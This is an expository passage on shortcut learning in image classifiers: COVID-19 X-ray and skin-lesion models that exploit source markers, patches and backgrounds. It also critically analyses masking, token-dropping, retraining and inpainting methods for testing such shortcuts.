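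Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from without seeing the lungs. They shrank each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide. They then trained AlexNet to sort the masked images into four collections: the COVID-19 repository (144 images), two large general collections (NIH and CheXpert), and a set of children's X-rays from Kaggle. In a second experiment, the network only had to separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, but one of the other collections was left out of training and used for the test. The table gives the AUCs.

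| COVID-19 pictures compared with | Collection included in training | Collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.62 |
| Kaggle (children) | 0.993 | 0.36 |

The middle column shows that the outer part of an X-ray is enough to identify its source. Differences in contrast and picture shape could have revealed the source, so the researchers also evened out the contrast and cropped the pictures to similar proportions. The lowest AUC was still 0.921, although the network assigned only 59 of the 144 COVID-19 pictures to the right collection, down from 88.

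One published classifier had reached 98% accuracy on 50 pictures from the COVID-19 repository and 50 from the Kaggle collection. This is very weak evidence that it had learned to recognise the disease, because AlexNet could separate the two sources almost perfectly with most of the lungs hidden. The AlexNet result doesn't show that the published classifier ignored the lungs, because Maguolo and Nanni trained new networks on the masked pictures instead of testing that classifier. This design, which Xiao and colleagues also used with backgrounds, rules out missingness bias as the cause of the high scores, because the black square was present throughout training.

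An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing. The network tended to give the children's X-rays higher COVID-19 scores than the COVID-19 pictures. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that each of the other collections has a uniform look, while the COVID-19 repository does not because doctors all over the world contributed to it. The network apparently learned to recognise the two other collections in its training data and labelled nearly everything else COVID-19. A classifier that worked this way would report COVID-19 in most pictures from an unfamiliar hospital, whether or not the patients had it.

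### Exchanging the letters on two X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, edited X-rays to test networks trained on complete images. They imitated the published classifiers, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from the public repository and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital. Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality marker, the lettering that identifies the patient's left or right side. The marker's style differed between the two sources.

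The researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the COVID-19 pictures. They measured the output in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to COVID-19. Zero corresponds to 50%. The table shows the log odds that DeGrave and colleagues report, with the probabilities in brackets.

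| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 picture receives the other marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |
| Picture without COVID-19 receives the other marker | −13.86 (0.0001%) | −0.01 (49.8%) |
| Shoulders moved up in a picture without COVID-19 | −11.24 (0.001%) | −4.77 (0.8%) |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker. Judging by the published *p*-values, none of these swaps lowered the score of the COVID-19 picture as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised the score of the other picture more. The size of the edit therefore cannot explain the effect. Most random patches contain no lettering, so this control cannot show whether the network responds to the style of the marker or to any unfamiliar text. But swapping the two markers moved the scores in opposite directions, as expected if the network had linked each style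 to a label.

None of the three edits changed the network's answer at a 50% threshold. In this pair, the COVID-19 marker was not quite enough to outweigh the rest of the other X-ray, and the network still classified the COVID-19 X-ray as COVID-19 without its own marker. The edits show that the marker strongly affected the network's output, but a single pair cannot show how often it decides a diagnosis.

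DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative program to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. Their classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. The program often changed the markers and the edges of the image, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as the real disease would. The test shows that the classifiers use features the program altered, but it doesn't separate the effect of the markers and edges from that of the signs of disease in the lungs.

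### Skin pictures with the lesion hidden

For skin cancer, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed medical information step by step. They used 872 close-up pictures from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a larger collection from several clinics. Besides the originals, they made three versions of each picture:

- **Only skin:** The lesion is black, but its outline remains visible.
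- **Box:** A black rectangle hides the outline too.
- **Large box:** The rectangle measures at least 250 by 250 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, which is about 70% of the area.

They trained and tested a separate network on each version. Performance fell when they blacked out the lesion and again when they hid its outline. Even with the large box, the AUC stayed above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on 100 unedited pictures. A network given only completely black pictures scored 0.50, so the remaining strip of skin must have carried information about the label.

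The comparison with dermatologists exaggerates the result, because they judged different pictures. The atlas contains many clear teaching examples. A standard checklist of seven visible features reached an AUC of 0.917 on it, so its unedited pictures are probably easier to diagnose than those the dermatologists saw.

Bissoto and colleagues argue that the large box leaves none of the information doctors use, but its size may still be a clue, as in ImageNet-9. They used a larger box for lesions that needed one, and melanomas, the most dangerous skin cancers, tend to be bigger than harmless lesions. Using the same size of box in every picture would have removed this clue. As with the masked X-rays, the result does not show that ordinary skin classifiers depend on what remains in the picture.

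### Coloured patches beside the lesion

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of both adding and removing a coloured patch, an oval chart for checking the camera's colours. In their selection of ISIC pictures, the patch appeared with 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

They trained a VGG16 network on the unedited pictures and counted a predicted cancer probability of 40% or more as a positive result. They then used inpainting to replace the patches in benign test pictures with artificial skin, and pasted patches into 361 malignant ones, leaving out pictures where the patch would overlap the lesion. They also trained a second network on pictures with all the patches inpainted. The table shows how often each network was right.

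| Test pictures | Trained on originals | Trained with patches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch present | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch inpainted | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The first network needed the patch to recognise about a fifth of the benign lesions that had one. When a patch was added to pictures of malignant lesions, the network usually classified them as benign. According to the paper, this happened to 69.5% of the cancers the network had originally detected, but the paper's table gives 69.5% as the share of all 361 pictures. The share of the originally detected cancers is about 78%.

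Nauta and colleagues checked whether the patches lowered the predicted probability of cancer only by hiding useful skin. They inpainted the same areas of the malignant pictures without adding a patch, and the large drops in probability disappeared. The patch itself must therefore have caused most of the effect.

However, a learned link between patches and benign lesions is only part of the explanation. The second network was trained on pictures without patches, yet its detection rate fell by almost 33 points when they appeared. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it reacted unpredictably to the patches because they were unfamiliar. It may also have learned a weaker form of the shortcut from traces of patches that remained after inpainting.

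The second network shows that a large drop can occur without the original training bias, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the first network's 69.5-point drop came from the learned link. Subtracting the second network's drop from the first's leaves 37 points, but the first network was trained on thousands of patches, so their unfamiliarity should have affected it less.

For benign lesions, comparing unedited pictures with and without patches would have suggested a larger effect. The first network correctly classified 99.9% of those with a patch and 53.7% of those without one, a difference of 46 points, but removing the patches lowered its accuracy by 21 points. The pictures with patches therefore seem to have been easier for other reasons too, unless the inpainting left traces that helped the network. Comparing tagged and untagged horse photographs could mislead in the same way.

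Violet surgical ink can also push a classifier towards reporting cancer. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied this effect with three sets of pictures of 130 lesions each. They describe the network they tested as approved for use as a medical device in the European market. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and increased the number of harmless moles it reported as cancer.

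### Do the classifiers fail at other hospitals?

DeGrave and colleagues tested their X-ray networks on pictures from other hospitals as well as on edited ones. They added a second pair of sources, from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts because the hospitals were more alike. They trained networks on each pair and tested them on both. The AUCs were above 0.99 on new pictures from the training sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on pictures from the other pair.

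The researchers say the networks trained on the first pair lost half of their predictive performance. This fits the AUCs if performance is measured as the distance from 0.5, the score for guessing. Allen School (2021), the news page of the researchers' department, describes the same result as accuracy "reduced by half", which could wrongly suggest that the networks went from nearly always right to right half the time.

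A drop in performance at another hospital can have causes other than shortcuts. The COVID-19 images in the first pair came mostly from scientific publications, which tend to show clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test using only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and simpler networks did no better. Together with the edits, these results make shortcuts the best explanation, but they don't show how much of the drop came from the markers.

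A classifier can also perform well at new hospitals by using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the old and the new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the test at the new hospitals. The position of the shoulders also remained a usable cue across the two pairs. Even an AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks recognised the disease.

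Bissoto and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on masked ISIC pictures and tested them on the masked atlas. The networks did worse than when they were trained and tested on the same collection, but still better than chance. The two collections may share spurious cues, or the large boxes may reveal the size of lesions in both. Maguolo and Nanni's networks, in contrast, did poorly on a new collection because each collection had its own look.

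Nauta and colleagues measured the fall to 19.1% on images with pasted patches, and they did not test their networks at another hospital. The figure would predict a clinic's error rate only if patches regularly appeared beside cancers there and affected the network as the pasted ones did.

Haynes later applied both kinds of test to networks that had first been trained on either ImageNet or other chest X-rays, then on small COVID-19 collections. The networks that started with X-rays lost less performance on new collections, and a test with hidden regions showed that they depended less on areas outside the lungs. The earlier X-ray training may have improved both separately, so the comparison doesn't prove that depending less on those areas caused the better performance.

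There is little sign that the COVID-19 classifiers harmed patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably used them rarely or never in clinical care, since they usually relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the criticised models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### From editing pictures to choosing better data

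The networks in the editing experiments on markers, patches and ink date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current medical models. The experiments also influenced how researchers think about training data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply images both with and without the disease, so that a model can no longer predict the label just by recognising the hospital.

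Other methods look for cues before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest, that property is a possible shortcut. The method found that sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. AutoQC, a free program described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, standardises large X-ray collections and selects images for people to check.

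These checks cover only the properties that someone thought to include, and each result applies to a particular combination of pictures. BIMCV, from the Valencia region, was one of the three collections without sharpness or contrast cues. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 pictures from an earlier BIMCV release but their pictures without COVID-19 from another collection, PadChest. Networks trained on that combination still did much worse on pictures from elsewhere.

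## Does a masked picture test the cue, or the model's reaction to the mask?

Nauta and colleagues trained their second skin-image network on pictures without coloured patches, yet it missed many more cancers when patches were added beside them. Evidently, an unfamiliar edit can change a classifier's answers even when little in the training data linked that edit to a label. Hiding part of a picture may have the same effect.

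Training largely determines how a network will label new pictures like the ones it learned from, but it hardly constrains how the network will label a photograph with a black rectangle in the middle. If the label changes after an experimenter masks a suspected cue, the change alone doesn't show whether the network needed the information under the mask or reacted to the mask itself. An unchanged label can also mislead, because a mask that resembles the object may keep the score for that object high.

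Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large the reaction to missing pixels can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs labelled 76.68% of the unedited test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks of the same design, trained on altered pictures, reached 63.53% on them. The drop therefore has two parts:

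76.68 − 0.5 = (76.68 − 63.53) + (63.53 − 0.5) ≈ 13 + 63.

The remaining pixels held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so lost information explains only about 13 points of the drop. The other 63 points were lost because the ordinary network could not use scattered pixels on a flat colour. Few shortcut tests damage a picture this badly, and the share due to each cause will differ from test to test, but measuring the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to separate them.

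### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how models react to masks. They took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, divided each into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed more and more of the squares. They painted the squares black for a ResNet-50 and deleted them from the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They removed squares at random, most important first, or least important first, using a heatmap as a rough guide to importance.

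The ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly in all three removal orders, including the one that removed the least important squares first. If lost information were the only cause, that order should have done little harm at the start. With half the squares black, the model's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black, while the transformer classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

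The researchers also used WordNet to measure how closely each changed label was related to the original. With a quarter of the picture black, the ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones, while the transformer's were still related. Average colours, random colours and random pixels gave similar results to black, and other convolutional networks had the same problem. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Blurring also removes less information, since people can still roughly recognise ImageNet pictures that are blurred all over.

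Scattered squares are probably a worse case than the single box that many background tests use. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large squares. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on images with small squares blacked out. Averaged over all amounts of masking, its accuracy was about 18% when they blacked out squares in random order and 34% when they started with the most important ones. They explain that the important squares tend to lie together and look less like a maze. A single box should therefore shift predictions towards puzzles less, although it still has an unnatural colour and a sharp edge.

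The drift towards "carton" is a problem for ImageNet-W, where a rise in correct carton labels counts as evidence that a network uses the watermark. Covering the picture probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the Arabic text has only a weak effect. A cleaner comparison would use a plain overlay, such as half-transparent white bars that cover the same area as the Chinese text.

### Explanations that change with the colour of the mask

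Missingness bias also affects tools that researchers use to find shortcuts. The widely used method LIME hides random regions in many copies of a picture, then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which regions are visible. Each region's weight in the formula is its estimated importance.

LIME's explanations of a ResNet-50 depend heavily on the colour used to hide regions of the image, although they should not. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours, made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off, and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. A LIME explanation that highlights a watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut if the experimenter has tried only one colour.

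A common check on such explanations, which masks the most important regions and counts how many labels change, has the same weakness. When Jain and colleagues tried it on the ResNet-50, masking regions from the model's own explanations changed the labels about as fast as masking regions from the transformer's explanations or regions picked at random. The black squares affected the model so strongly that it mattered little what they covered.

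### Deleting patches instead of painting over them

The method that Jain and colleagues used for the transformer, token dropping, puts nothing in place of the missing region:

1. The program cuts the picture into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels.
2. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position.
3. It deletes the tokens for the unwanted region. The other tokens keep their original positions.
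4. It passes the shorter sequence to the attention layers, which combine information from all the tokens and accept sequences of any length.

A convolutional network cannot skip a region this way, because its filters slide across the whole picture and need a value at every point.

To test how unusual a shortened sequence is for a transformer, Jain and colleagues trained a second ViT-S with half of the tokens missing. It responded to missing tokens much as the original did, but a ResNet-50 trained with black squares behaved very differently from the original ResNet-50. This is good evidence that token dropping causes little extra disruption in the transformer. The transformer's LIME explanations also agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but this isn't further evidence, because token dropping doesn't use a colour.

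Patches do not follow the outline of an object, and Jain and colleagues delete a whole patch even when the region to be removed covers only part of it. For example, if the characters in the ImageNet-W watermark are as tall as they are wide, about 36 pixels, the text touches three or four rows of patches. Removing it would delete 42 to 56 of the 196 patches, or 21% to 29% of the picture, including much of the object behind the text.

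Dropping tokens also preserves the shape of the gap, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. A fish-shaped gap leaves a different set of positions from a round one. The patches make the outline coarse, but a network could still respond to it, so Balasubramanian and Feizi overstate the case when they write that token dropping makes a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask.

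Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how a mask's shape affects convolutional networks. They masked the object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which preserved the masked area but destroyed its shape. A black or grey mask in the shape of sunglasses helped a ResNet-50 keep answering "sunglasses" after the sunglasses were covered. Masks can also lead to wrong answers. When a black mask covered a prairie grouse, the network often answered "black grouse". The comparison is imperfect, because moving the quarters can uncover parts of the object, but the errors make sense only if the network used the mask as evidence.

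Their alternative for convolutional networks, layer masking, applies the mask at every layer. It fills a narrow strip just inside the edge of the gap with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters do not respond to a sharp border. A ResNet-50 using this method was still more than 70% accurate with half of the small squares removed at random. Layer masking can therefore reduce the bias in convolutional networks, as token dropping does in transformers.

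*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* deletes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the right class falls. It then compares the effect of deleting tokens outside the object's box with that of deleting tokens inside it. Missingness bias should be very small, because the input keeps 195 of its 196 tokens. But the method is likely to underestimate large cues, such as a lawn or a wide watermark, because they cover many patches and deleting one leaves most of the cue in place.

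### Do transformers really have an advantage?

An early comparison, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), found that transformers were more robust to blacked-out patches than a ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues also found less bias in ViT-S than in a ResNet-50 when they painted the patches black, and even less in ViT-S when they dropped the patches' tokens instead. But the ResNet-50 is an older design. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeated the patch test with newer networks and found that Swin transformers were only slightly more robust than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design.

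A model's reaction to the mask also depends on its training. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that both ViT-S and ResNet-50 became much more robust when their training included pictures with missing patches. Such training could explain differences between pretrained networks that experimenters download, but not the difference Jain and colleagues found, because they used only cropping and flipping for both kinds of network.

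More recent evidence is mixed. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranks patches by how strongly they are associated with the network's summary of the whole picture. The highest-ranked patches lay mostly on the background. Masking more than half of all patches, starting with the highest-ranked, did not lower accuracy, and for one transformer accuracy rose by 1.2%. Masking 70% of the patches, starting with the lowest-ranked, where the objects were, lowered accuracy by up to 60%. If these networks had only been reacting badly to the masks, both kinds of masking should have lowered accuracy substantially.

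A medical example is less reassuring. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. To measure such shifts, they compare how often a model predicts each class on masked and unmasked pictures. If *q* is the share of masked pictures that receive a label and *p* the share of unmasked ones, then

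missingness bias = Σ *q* × ln(*q* / *p*),

summed over all labels. Suppose a model answers "tumour" for half of the unmasked scans but only a quarter of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.25 × ln(0.5) + 0.75 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.13.

On one collection of medical pictures, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and still 0.150 when the transformer's attention layers ignored the masked patches, which is equivalent to dropping them. Filling the patches with the average colour reduced it to 0.097. This suggests that dropping patches does not solve the problem. However, random masks sometimes hide the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer, and the formula still counts the shift towards that answer as bias.

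Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less work. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that its answers on masked pictures match its answers on the complete ones. This reduced the bias in the same collection to about 0.009. But a shortcut test is meant to show whether the answer changes when the cue is removed, and a correction fitted to keep answers the same could hide part of that change.

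In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a clear benefit from ignoring patches in a transformer for breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order given by various heatmaps and recorded the model's confidence along the way. If a heatmap is accurate, confidence should fall faster than when patches are removed in random order. The table shows average confidence over the whole process for the best heatmap under each removal method.

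| Method of removal | Random order | Best heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention layers ignore the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, the best heatmap looked barely better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, but the table suggests that much of the problem came from using a black that was darker than anything in the test scans. Filling the patches with each scan's darkest value gave most of the benefit of attention masking. The model's accuracy was only 57% on three classes, so a stronger model might behave differently.

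These two medical studies are compatible. Ignoring patches can make it clearer which regions matter while the model's answers still lean towards one class.

### Training a new network on masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by making the mask familiar to the networks they test. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), takes both the training and the test pictures and replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels held information that the new networks could not find elsewhere.

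Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is no longer the one they wanted to explain. Their toy example shows how much this can matter. It has 16 inputs, only four of which contain a signal about the label. All 16 also contain the same random noise, at varying strengths but typically about ten times as strong as the signal. When the researchers replaced the 12 inputs without a signal first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, but the retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers began replacing the four useful inputs.

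Hooker and colleagues treat the original model's early drop in accuracy as misleading because the 12 inputs contain no information about the label, but the original model did use them. It combined all 16 inputs so that the disturbance cancelled out, and removing the 12 prevented this. A retrained model can find a new combination of the remaining four, so retraining tests whether the information is still available, which may differ from what the original model relied on.

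If researchers cut the source tag out of every horse photograph and trained a new classifier on the edited pictures, that classifier would have to recognise horses in some other way. Good accuracy would show that the tag is unnecessary for the task, but the original classifier might still depend on it.

Masking random regions during training, as Jain and colleagues did with half of the squares, suits this purpose better. The network adapts to masks but can still learn the suspected cue, which the experimenter can then mask in the test pictures. However, it is still a new network, and training with missing regions may make it rely less on any single part of a picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches handled grey masks well but still used the masks' shape to predict classes such as sunglasses.

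*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further problem with using ROAR to compare heatmaps, a persistent bias in the scores related to how blurry a heatmap is. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can recover more of what was removed when the gaps are small and scattered than when there is one large gap.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

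Inpainting avoids both the black hole and the new network. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, explain the reasoning behind it. To find out what a classifier would answer without a region, one should consider everything that could plausibly have been there and average the answers:

P(label | rest) = Σ P(fill | rest) × P(label | rest, fill),

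where "rest" is the visible part of the picture and the sum runs over all possible fills. A generative program supplies samples of likely fills. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built an inpainting program into three existing methods for making heatmaps. They report that the heatmaps located objects more accurately and depended less on the methods' settings. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) likewise favours inpainting because the edited pictures stay close to real ones.

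The formula also reveals a weakness, because a likely fill is one that fits the surroundings, so the program may put the cue back. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the experimenter erases part of the snow, the program draws more snow. To use invented numbers, suppose it does so in 95 of 100 attempts, and the classifier's confidence in "husky" is 100% with snow and 20% without. The average confidence is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96%. The experimenter would measure a drop of 4 points, although confidence falls by 80 points when the snow is actually gone.

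Inpainting can also restore the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a program may redraw a dog's hidden snout because a snout is what most likely belongs there. According to *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), a shadow left by the removed object can lead the program to draw the object again, and fine texture around the gap can have a similar effect. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) identifies two related faults, "mask hallucination" and "mask-shape bias", and counters them by training the program with enlarged and reshaped masks.

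These faults matter most for cues that the rest of the picture makes likely. A horse in a field doesn't make copyright text likely, so a program will usually fill the masked corner with grass. The same goes for a coloured patch beside a mole, if the mask covers all of it. Snow around a husky or water around a boat is much harder to remove this way.

### Is any fill neutral?

Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They measured how much information each fill removed by how far the network's scores fell, and how unusual the resulting picture was by its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. The fills that removed more information also made the pictures more unusual. When the network was given a picture made entirely of the fill, it confidently named a class in most cases, so a colour that looks empty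 to a person can count as evidence for a label.

They also compared hiding a picture bit by bit with revealing it bit by bit on an empty background. About 80% of the total score came from pictures still close to the training data when they hid it, but from pictures far from the training data when they revealed it. By the same logic, the objection is weaker for a test that removes a small source tag than for one that blacks out most of a photograph to see whether the remaining part is enough.

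Picard and colleagues propose a fill image that brings the features just before a network's last layer close to zero. It gave a better balance than the other fills, but they had to compute it separately for each network.

The right fill can also depend on what the images show. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deals with maps of defects on silicon wafers, where zero already means background. Filling with zeros is therefore natural, while blurring may leave part of the defect visible. Switching between the two fills also changed how the tested networks ranked.

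One response is to use several fills, because white stands out against dark features and black against pale ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses blurring, solid colours and hue changes that preserve brightness. If the label changes under every fill, no single colour can be responsible, but the mask's outline still could be, since all the fills share it. Another response is to count only the changes that the suspected shortcut would cause. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) measures the shift towards one specific, plausible class, because an unusual picture can push the model towards almost any other. Under this rule, a flatworm picture relabelled as a crossword puzzle would not count as evidence about the background.

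### Are pasted edges to blame for the background gap?

Composites have no blacked-out regions, but they have pasted edges, which ordinary photographs lack. If these edges lower accuracy equally on both kinds of composite, the effect cancels out of the background gap. But unfamiliar edges could also make the object harder to recognise, and so give the background more influence than it has in real photographs.

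Xiao and colleagues trained one network on composites with random backgrounds and another on composites with own-class backgrounds. Both networks were equally used to pasted edges, but the gap was practically zero for the first and 23 points for the second. Getting used to the edges therefore does not remove the gap. The networks differed in whether the background predicted the label during training.

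Both are new networks, as in ROAR, so their results are not direct evidence of what an ordinary classifier does. But the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the original photographs, which have no pasted edges, had a gap of 20 points. That gap was slightly smaller than the gap for the network trained on own-class composites, when it should have been much larger if unfamiliar edges had greatly inflated it.

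## Which controls separate the cue's effect from the effect of editing?

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labels 96.2% of the unedited ImageNet-9 pictures correctly, but only 76.3% of the composites with random backgrounds. The wrong backgrounds do not explain the whole loss of 19.9 points. When Xiao and colleagues gave each object a new background from its own class, the network still scored only 82.3%. The loss therefore has two parts:

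96.2 − 76.3 = (96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3) = 13.9 + 6.0.

The network's accuracy falls by 13.9 percentage points, or about 560 of the 4,050 test pictures, when the object is placed on a new background from the right class. It falls by another 6.0 points, or about 240 pictures, when the new background comes from a random class. This second drop is the background gap, which ranges from 6 to 22 points among the ten networks in the study.

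The composites with own-class backgrounds are a matched control, meaning an edit of the same kind and size that leaves the suspected cue's information unchanged. Both kinds of composite have rough edges and small traces of the original background, so subtracting one score from the other should remove much of the effect of these flaws.

Without the control, two very different networks would look alike:

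| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on originals | Total loss | Lost with an own-class background | Lost in addition with a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 19.9 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 20.7 | 6.4 | 14.3 |

About 70% of the ImageNet network's accuracy loss comes with any replacement of the background, while about 70% of the IN-9L network's loss comes from the background's class. Comparing only the originals with the random composites would miss this difference, because both networks would seem to depend on the background to the same degree. Among the other eight networks, too, those trained on ImageNet all lost more from the replacement than from the class, and those trained on IN-9L all lost more from the class.

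### What do the 13.9 points contain?

Bad editing surely accounts for some of the 13.9 points, but not necessarily all. The outlining program may clip a leg or an antenna, and Xiao and colleagues removed only the worst outlines by hand. The pasted object may also not cover all the tiles in the new background.

But swapping in an own-class background also removes the object's original scene. The new background matches the object only at the level of the nine broad classes, and "bird" alone covers 52 of ImageNet's narrower classes. A duck taken from a pond may end up on the dry plain behind an ostrich. The test counts both as bird backgrounds, although only the pond goes with ducks. If the network relied on the pond, the effect of losing it is included in the 13.9 points and not in the background gap.

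Fine detail in the background may matter too. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary networks did better with blurred backgrounds than with black ones, but worse than with sharp backgrounds from the object's own class. The worse performance may be due to the lost detail or to the blur itself.

Artefacts alone also do not explain the difference between the two ResNet-50s well. The networks have the same design, were tested on the same composites and had never trained on composites, yet one lost 13.9 points with own-class backgrounds and the other 6.4. The ImageNet network's extra labels, such as "coral reef", may be part of the reason. If it labels a pasted fish "coral reef", it is responding to the background, but it can make the same error on both kinds of composite, and the error then cancels out when the gap is calculated. In that case the control subtracts too much, and the 6.0-point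 gap would still describe the effect of switching among the nine kinds of background but would understate the background's total influence.

The traces of the original background also make the gap too small. A dog pasted onto a reef may still have a fringe of grass around it, so even the random composites contain a little of the right background.

A better control would keep the original scene and add only the marks of editing. The experimenter would have to cut out the object, fill the hole, and paste the object slightly to one side, because pasting it back in the same place would reproduce the picture exactly. Nauen and colleagues' program can make such composites for training, but ImageNet-9 does not include any for testing.

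### Pasting can make the background more decisive

Subtraction works if editing and the background have additive effects. Effects on accuracy are not additive, because accuracy only records whether the model ranked the correct class first.

Suppose a network's confidence margin is the score of the right class minus the score of the best wrong class, so that the answer is right when the margin is positive. Five animals supply 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 points of evidence for the right class. A suitable background adds 2 points and an unsuitable one takes away 3. Cutting and pasting weakens each animal's evidence by another 3 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

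| Evidence from the animal | Intact, suitable background | Intact, unsuitable background | Pasted, suitable background | Pasted, unsuitable background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| **Right answers** | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The background changes the margin by 5 points in every row, whether or not the animal has been edited. But it changes one answer in five in the intact pictures and three in five in the composites. The background gap measured on composites would therefore be 60 percentage points, three times the gap for the same backgrounds in real photographs. The matched control cannot correct this, because editing also lowers the margin by 3 points for animals on suitable backgrounds.

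The background changes the network's answer only when the remaining evidence from the animal is above −2 and no higher than 3. Pasting moves two more animals into that range, but heavier damage would push them below it. If pasting removed 13 points of that evidence, the network would get every composite wrong on either background, and the gap would be zero. The gap measured on composites can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap on unedited photographs.

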